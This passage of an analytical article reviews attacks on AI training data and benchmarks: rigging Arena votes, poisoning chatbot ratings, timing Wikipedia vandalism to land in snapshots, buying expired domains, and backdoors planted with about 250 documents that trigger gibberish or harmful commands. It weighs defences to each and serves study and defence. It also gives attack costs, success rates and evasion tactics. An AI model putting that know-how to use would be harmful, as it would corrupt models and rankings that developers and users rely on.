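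Rejecting repeated questions looks by far the most effective, but the $99,000 estimate is probably too high because it assumes that the attacker must pay to recognize the target's answer to each new question. Min and colleagues found that their attack still worked with questions they hadn't prepared for. The rule also has to cover questions that don't lead to a vote, because otherwise the attacker can reuse a question until the target appears.

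Even several thousand dollars is little compared with the money that depends on the ranking. Huang and colleagues concede that a rich attacker could hire real people to vote, and that this would be almost impossible to prevent.

### Testing one voter's choices

Another defence is to look for voters whose choices are too unlikely given everyone else's. Huang and colleagues' version of this test works roughly as follows:

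1. For each vote, use the ratings to estimate the probability that an ordinary voter would make the same choice.
2. Multiply these probabilities to get L, the likelihood of the whole run of votes, and calculate T = −2 ln L. A higher T means a less likely run.
3. Simulate many ordinary voters, and find the share whose T is at least as high. This share is the p-value.
4. Flag the voter if the p-value is below 1%.

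Suppose that someone is trying to promote model X, which usually loses:

| Vote | Choice | Probability | L so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X over A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | B over C | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 3 | X over D | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| 4 | X over A | 0.30 | 0.0108 |
| 5 | E over F | 0.70 | 0.00756 |
| 6 | X over B | 0.25 | 0.00189 |
| 7 | X over D | 0.20 | 0.000378 |

L can't serve as the p-value, because any particular run of votes is unlikely. Even an ordinary voter who chose the favourite in all of the first six battles would have an L of only 0.12. Six battles have only 64 possible outcomes, so the site can calculate the p-value without simulation, by adding up the probabilities of every outcome with a T of at least 12.5, the score of the voter being tested. The total is 1.2%, which is suspicious but not enough to flag the voter. After the seventh vote, T is 15.8 and the p-value falls to about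 0.25%, so the site flags the voter.

The test would be much less useful if X were a leading model. If X normally beats each opponent 75% of the time, a voter who always chooses X is making the most likely choice every time, so the p-value is 1 however many votes the person casts. A site could also look for voters who agree with the majority too consistently, since an honest voter would choose the favourite in 20 such battles in a row only 0.3% of the time.

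Attackers can also hide by voting normally in some battles. Huang and colleagues caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in those battles. In one of Min and colleagues' tests, making about 20% of the votes look ordinary reduced the detection rate to 20% and the attacker's gain in rank by less than 15%.

Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly inaccurate ratings to help detect voters who copy them. Suppose voters really prefer A to B 55% of the time, but the published ratings imply that they prefer B to A 55% of the time. A vote for B is then 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 times as likely to come from a copier as from an honest voter. Ten such votes are about 7 times as likely to come from a copier. Adding more noise to the ratings exposes copiers after fewer votes but puts more models in the wrong order, which seems a poor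 tradeoff for a site whose purpose is to rank them.

The operator published its own test in 2024. For each vote, the test calculates how often past voters made a choice at least as favourable to the second-listed model. It then combines the results using Fisher's method, as SpamBayes does with word scores. It checks each voter at five random points in their first 100 votes so that attackers can't plan around the checks. As published, the formula treats only surprising votes for the second-listed model as suspicious, so a site should run it in both directions. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a site where people vote on AI answers about scientific literature, adopted the same formula.

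Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 anomalous users, who had typed repetitive or meaningless questions, and 25 normal ones. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one of the normal users. The paper reports about 90% true positives, but that figure is the precision, the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14), and the test detected only 52% of the anomalous users. If one voter in 100 were anomalous and these rates held, the site would flag between seven and eight normal voters for each anomalous voter it flagged.

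Min and colleagues also tried filtering individual votes, discarding any vote for a model that the ratings gave less than a 30% chance of winning. Their two most effective attacks still raised the target model by 6 or 7 places. The filter also distorts honest results. If a model wins 75 of 100 battles against a rival, the filter deletes all 25 losses and leaves a perfect record.

### What Arena does now, and what its critics dispute

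According to Huang and colleagues, the site already had bot protection, limits on activity and detection of malicious users by January 2025, and was adding login and Google's reCAPTCHA. Its current public documents give less detail. The policy of April 2026 covers minimum votes and how the site chooses models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only if the voter casts them before seeing the models' names, and visitors are welcome to vote as often as they like. Neither document mentions CAPTCHAs, limits per account or a test for unusual voters. The site may still use all of these, and has some reason to keep the thresholds secret.

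*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized developers' private testing and unequal access to Arena's data, which became the main public dispute that year. Arena's current policy allows any developer to test several versions of a model before release, which can inflate a score without any false votes. If ten equally good versions have ratings with a random error of 10 points, the highest-rated one will score about 15 points too high on average. Arena marks such a score as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes. These should correct most of the error if the final score gives them enough weight.

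The paper also reported a 112% improvement from training on Arena data. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this result came from a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI model, not from votes on the site. The objection is fair about the public ranking, but the experiment still suggests that the data can change what a model learns.

### Ratings that train a chatbot directly

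Many chatbots let users rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and some developers train on these ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user could exploit such ratings to change the answers a model gives everyone. The simulated attacker could write prompts and rate the answers, but could not edit the answers or access the training system. Most experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 training examples, 200 of them from the attacker.

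When the model had to choose between two statements about an imaginary animal, it chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

The effect on open questions, which are closer to normal use, depended on the subject. On programming tasks, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw 60% of the time. But it did not repeat the invented facts, even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned, though it gave false answers 16% of the time in a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned. Ratings seem to work much better for making a model prefer something it can already do than for teaching it a new falsehood.

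Hillel and colleagues simulated the ratings and did not test limits on each user. They could not evaluate the safeguards that commercial systems may have, so the results don't show that one person could do this to a major chatbot. A single user would rarely supply 10% of a large company's ratings, but a smaller share may be enough, because the number of false ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time.

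A cap is therefore weaker here than on Arena. If a developer counted at most ten ratings per user, an attacker could supply 100 from ten accounts for about $14. The developer could probably do more by grouping rated conversations by subject and looking for claims that only a few accounts keep approving. The developer could then compare the old and new models' answers on those subjects before release, as in a dark launch. Insecure code was the attack that worked best on open questions, so every new version should also have to pass a test of the code it writes.

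## Wikipedia and the web crawl: moderation before the data is copied

Arena can delete a false vote and recalculate its ranking, but when Wikipedia's editors delete a false statement from an article, it remains in the copies that people have already downloaded. Developers generally train on such copies. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site and publishes snapshots of all its articles, twice a month for the English edition. If someone vandalizes an article just before the snapshot program reaches it, the snapshot and every dataset built from it will contain the vandalized version, even if an editor repairs the article ten minutes later.

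Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied this weakness, and a related one in image datasets, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Wikipedia is an attractive target because so many models are trained on it. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much larger text dataset.

### Where the 6.5% estimate comes from

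The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. They made no edits themselves and worked entirely from public records:

1. The snapshot program copies articles in a fixed order and takes nearly a day. From earlier runs, the researchers could usually estimate to within an hour when it would reach a given article.
2. They collected all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversals by words such as "revert" in the editors' comments. About half of the reversals came within 5 minutes, but 32% took more than an hour and 10% more than a day.
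3. They combined the two. A bad edit made too late misses the snapshot, while one made too early is more likely to be gone by then. With the best compromise, at least 6.5% of bad edits would end up in the snapshot.

This figure is better read as the chance that a single bad edit gets into the snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could control, which is how people often quote it. It is a cautious estimate of that chance, because the researchers assumed the worst timing for the attacker and allowed only one attempt per article. But it is far too high as an estimate of the share. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would require vandalizing every article in about a day, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that edit limits and IP address blocks would probably prevent that.

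Twenty-two of 35 other language editions were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when each article will be copied. Models for those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, because there is less other text.

### Wikipedia's own controls

Wikipedia stops some bad edits before they appear. Edit filters compare each edit with patterns that volunteers have written, and can block it, warn the user or tag it for review. On the English Wikipedia, an account must normally be four days old and have made ten edits before it can change semi-protected articles, most of which attract vandals.

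Other controls work after an edit appears. Programs score new edits for signs of vandalism, and ClueBot NG automatically undoes those that score high enough. Its operators set the threshold to keep false positives rare. Volunteers patrol the list of recent changes, often starting with edits that software has flagged. Many editors also follow particular articles and check every change to them.

The measured removal times leave out edits that the filters blocked, which makes Wikipedia's defences look weaker than they are. They also leave out bad edits that nobody noticed, which has the opposite effect. Editors therefore may not remove 90% of false statements within a day, even though 90% of reversals came that quickly. Obvious vandalism probably disappears much faster than a plausible but wrong date in an article that few people read.

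The minimum account age works like a contributor limit and has the same weakness, since an attacker can open accounts in advance and make ten harmless edits with each. The rule still makes a sudden attack from new accounts harder, which is useful when the attacker has to edit many protected articles within a day.

### Copying in random order, or waiting

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the snapshots. The first is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't tell when the program will reach a particular one. If copying takes 24 hours and a bad edit lasts 2.5 hours, the average they report, the program has about a 10% chance of copying the article during that time.

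An attacker who knew exactly when each article would be copied could get nearly every edit into the snapshot. Copying the articles in random order reduces that attacker's success to about 10%. This isn't comparable to the original 6.5%, which is a lower limit for an attacker with imprecise predictions. Random order adds almost no time, since copying the English edition already takes nearly a day. It doesn't help against edits that last longer than a day, or against an attacker who uses many accounts to restore a bad edit whenever someone removes it.

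The second change is for Wikipedia to hold its copy of the articles for a day, then apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. According to the researchers' data, extending the time for corrections from 5 minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits removed from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as many would remain. Only trusted editors' corrections would count, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good material.

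A developer doesn't have to wait for Wikipedia to adopt either change. Wikipedia publishes the full history of its articles, so the developer can choose the latest version of each article that stood unchanged for some minimum time. Suppose that an article has a good version from Monday, an honest correction at 11:00 on Tuesday, a false statement added at 11:50 and a reversal at 12:20. The snapshot program reaches it at noon on Tuesday:

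| Rule | Version in the dataset | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy immediately | false statement included | none |
| Copy, then apply a day of trusted corrections | correct and up to date | a day's delay, and a list of trusted editors |
| Use the latest version that stood for 24 hours | Monday's version | loses Tuesday's honest correction |

The last rule needs no list of trusted editors, but it can produce a badly outdated copy of an article about a current event that people edit every few minutes. For most articles, being a few days out of date hardly matters to a model whose training takes months. However long the waiting period, it won't remove a false edit that editors never recognize as false. This risk is greatest in articles that get little attention and in languages with few editors.

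### Expired domains and file hashes

With image datasets that list only web addresses, the attacker doesn't have to hurry. Someone who buys an expired domain controls its pictures for as long as they pay for it. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had expired by August 2022 and were for sale, and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000:

| Dataset | Released | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
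|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 230,000 |

The oldest dataset has the highest share of expired domains, but an attacker could control far more images in the newer ones. The $60 price that security agencies later quoted was for 0.01% of a dataset, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. An attack can succeed with far fewer. In a local simulation, the researchers replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, without changing any captions. The trained model then misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of cases. In a similar test, the poisoned images made a safety filter label harmless pictures as unsafe more than 90%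 of the time.

The researchers bought six domains from each of these datasets and, over six months, recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also checked whether anyone had carried out the attack by looking for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed, and found no sign of it. In one dataset, the only such domain belonged to a domain trader who served advertisements.

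Publishing a hash of each picture stops this attack, but it discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A hash check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, which had changed since 2018. It would do so even if a website had only resized or compressed them. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a picture to match it. Storing the original pictures avoids this loss, but it takes far more space and raises copyright and privacy problems.

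The curator should calculate each picture's hash when collecting it rather than when releasing the dataset. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

Six of the datasets now publish hashes, and the most popular download program can check them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had none. Carlini and colleagues say LAION-400M's hashes are optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

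### 250 documents for models of every size

Whether these precautions are strict enough depends on how much poison an attack needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes what was then the largest experiment on this question. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got either half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

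They compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of 50 meant the text had noticeably deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 for every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 documents were still enough to poison it.

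The researchers found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters on data meant to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. In fine-tuning also, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to an attack that taught a model to comply with harmful requests.

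Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, but slowly and at a rate that varied between runs. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. Their result is strong evidence that adding clean data doesn't reliably dilute poison, but 250 poisoned documents is not the threshold for every attack.

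### Why percentages mislead

Like a fixed threshold in a skew test, a percentage limit on poison lets more documents through as the dataset grows. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with a check that guarantees that at most 0.01% of the tokens are poisoned. The last row is an illustration of a much larger dataset:

| Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Poisoned documents allowed by a 0.01% limit |
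|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 710 |
| 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 15,500 |
| 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | about 890,000 |

The same limit allows nearly three times as many documents as the attack needs in the first case and more than 3,500 times as many in the last. Random inspection also becomes less effective as the dataset grows. If clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 documents from the smallest dataset for an even chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned documents, and about 430,000 from the 260-billion-token dataset.

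A better measure of a filter is how many poisoned documents it might leave behind. An attack with 100 failed in the experiment, and to leave only that many, a filter has to remove 90% of 1,000 poisoned documents or 99% of 10,000. Very few filters are that reliable, and a stricter one also produces more of the false alarms that make rare poison so hard to find.

Percentages still matter for attacks on a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately

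Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If the training objective responded smoothly to a little poison, theory would predict a = 2, so cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The fitted exponent was not a whole number, and it varied with the model's size and how long it had trained.

Halder and colleagues reproduced such exponents in a simplified model where much of the useful information comes from rare, extreme examples. Limiting their influence keeps out poison but also loses information. The exponent depends on q, which describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. It is 2 − 2/q when examples are plentiful compared with the number of features, and q/(q + 2) when both grow together. With q = 4, these are 1.5 and 0.67, so cutting the poison to a tenth would reduce the damage by a factor of about 32 in the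 first case but less than 5 in the second. Small amounts of poison may therefore do more general harm than a smooth theory predicts. Halder and colleagues didn't measure backdoors, so their results can't explain why 250 documents were enough for one.

A later experiment suggests that more complex attacks need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make a model that operates a computer run a harmful command. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them further on clean data in several stages. With 0.1% poison, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts containing a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request. The rates for the two smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. A rare trigger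 phrase worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even for the largest model.

The 0.1% share is roughly 500,000 documents. In a single run with the rare trigger, reducing the poison to 2,500 documents lowered the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. The gibberish experiment had a far stronger effect with a tenth as many documents, but this result shows that limiting the number of poisoned documents still helps. Even a 1.4% success rate could matter if the command takes over someone's computer. The paper recommends checking the training data and also controlling what such a model can execute, for example by running it in a restricted environment and asking a person to approve risky commands.

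### What survives crawling and filtering

All these experiments put the poison directly into the training data, but on the real web most of it would never get that far. In July 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* used its HALFLIFE method to estimate how much would reach the training data when outsiders add text to other people's web pages. For the main test, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many language-model datasets draw on, for pages with reader comments. In their own copies of these pages, they replaced existing comments with test text, then ran the copies through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

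| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 1,000,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Overall, about 0.13% of pages would carry the added text into the training data. The three filters together removed almost 95% of the pages that reached them, but mostly because of other content on the pages, not the added text. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with the added text, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. A filter for duplicate documents removed nothing more.

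At a rate of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the dataset would mean trying about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comments. That would be hard by hand but not for an automated program. The rate may be lower in a real attack, because the researchers did not post anything on live websites and their estimate doesn't account for spam filters and moderators. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments had forms that accepted posts without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the overall rate would fall to about 0.03%. A different crawler or set of filters could also change the result considerably.

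Advertisements were a much safer part of the page. The researchers examined more than a million ad slots in the archived pages and found no text advertisements, because the advertising network normally loads them after the page opens. Even when the researchers let 10,000 pages load fully, they found no advertiser's text that a crawler would have copied into the training data.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in clearer prose before training, which also removes most artificial-looking poison. After rewriting, the gibberish survived in 1.2% of the documents and a trigger for harmful answers in 6.7%, but ordinary claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would probably have stopped an attack like the one with 250 documents, but it is much less effective against propaganda. It also takes a lot of computing and can introduce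 errors, so it makes most sense for developers who already rewrite their data to improve its quality.

The researchers also trained models on such claims. With 0.1% poison, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the promoted company or product 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% without poison. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, the difference shrank from 19 percentage points to less than 3. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models, whereas the harmful-command backdoor was stronger in larger models. Clean training may correct an opinion that affects many answers more easily than a behaviour that appears only with a trigger, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

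### Poison Fountain

Most attackers hide what they are doing, but in January 2026 a group launched an open campaign called Poison Fountain. It asked website owners to add links that would lead AI companies' crawlers to a practically endless supply of bad training data. The data consisted of program code with logic errors and other bugs, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). The organizers regarded AI as a threat to humanity and wanted to damage it. A source told The Register, a technology news site, that the organizers worked for major US AI companies.

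At the launch, Landymore could not say how many websites would join or how easily AI companies could remove the data. There is still no public evidence that the campaign has damaged a model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that AI companies filter their data extensively, which makes commercial models much harder to poison, but it gives no measurements.

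According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a group on Reddit got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. An AI search summary can repeat text from web pages retrieved during the search, so this isn't evidence that the false story entered any model's training data.

Poison Fountain aimed to cause general damage, which depends more on the share of bad data than on the number of documents. At 1,000 tokens per page, 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token dataset would be 15 million pages. A public campaign is easier to defend against because a developer can follow the same links and block the sources, though copies on other websites would be harder to block. Running the code would expose some of the bugs, but a program with a logic error may run without warning and give the wrong answer.

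### Limits when the authors are unknown

A developer who downloads a web page usually knows its address but not who wrote it, so a limit per account is impossible. The closest substitute is a cap on the number of documents from each domain. Suppose an attacker wants 250 documents in the dataset and new domains cost $10 each:

| Cap per domain | Domains needed | Cost | Kept from an honest site with 5,000 pages |
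|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $10 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 3 | $30 | 100 |
| 10 | 25 | $250 | 10 |
| 1 | 250 | $2,500 | 1 |

Domain caps are therefore a poor defence against attacks that need only a few hundred documents. Even the strictest cap leaves such an attack affordable, and the cap discards nearly all of a useful website. Caps work better against an attempt to flood the dataset. With a cap of 100 pages per domain, an attacker would need 150,000 domains to supply 15 million pages, which would cost $1.5 million.

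A domain is also an unreliable substitute for an author. A blogging service may host millions of unrelated writers under one domain, so the cap should apply to each blog. Comments pose the opposite problem, because one person can post them on thousands of domains without exceeding any domain's cap.

Removing duplicates can help against poisoned comments, but only if the developer compares passages instead of whole documents. The test comments in the HALFLIFE study averaged 37.5 words. If someone posts the same comment of that length on 250 different 1,000-word pages, the pages share less than 4% of their text and don't look like duplicates. A check for repeated passages could reduce the 250 comments to one, but an attacker can avoid it by rewording each comment. The check would also remove repeated copies of common quotations and legal notices, which does little harm.

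Under the consensus rule that the security agencies suggest, repetition across websites is instead a reason to trust a caption or statement. The developer therefore has to count the websites before removing duplicates, because removing them erases the evidence of agreement. Counting independent owners would be better than counting domains, because an attacker can put the same statement on 25 domains for $250. The consensus rule favours common knowledge over specialist sources, which may be the only sources for some true statements.

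Where a cap is too crude, a developer could use source reputation instead, keeping everything from sources with a long record of reliable content but only a random tenth of the documents from unknown ones. An attacker using unknown sources would then need to get about 2,500 documents through the other filters for 250 to enter the dataset. The developer would also lose 90% of the legitimate material from small websites, which may include much of what exists in a minority language. In those cases, paying people who know the language to check a sample of the sources seems better than applying the same rule everywhere.

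Filters should judge the reputation of whoever wrote the text as well as that of the website. Readers of a respected newspaper may post anonymously below its articles, and a filter that scores the whole page treats their comments as part of the newspaper. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* recommends separating comments from the main text, then either removing them or filtering them more strictly. Removing them loses some natural conversation and useful corrections, but it blocks the poisoning route that the study measured and keeps the articles.

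A domain can also keep its good reputation after it expires and someone else buys it, so the developer should treat it as a new source. The developer can look for such changes by comparing ownership records and successive crawls, as Carlini and colleagues did when they looked for past attacks. Comparing crawls also shows which comments are new, and the developer can hold those back until the site's moderators have had time to remove any malicious ones.
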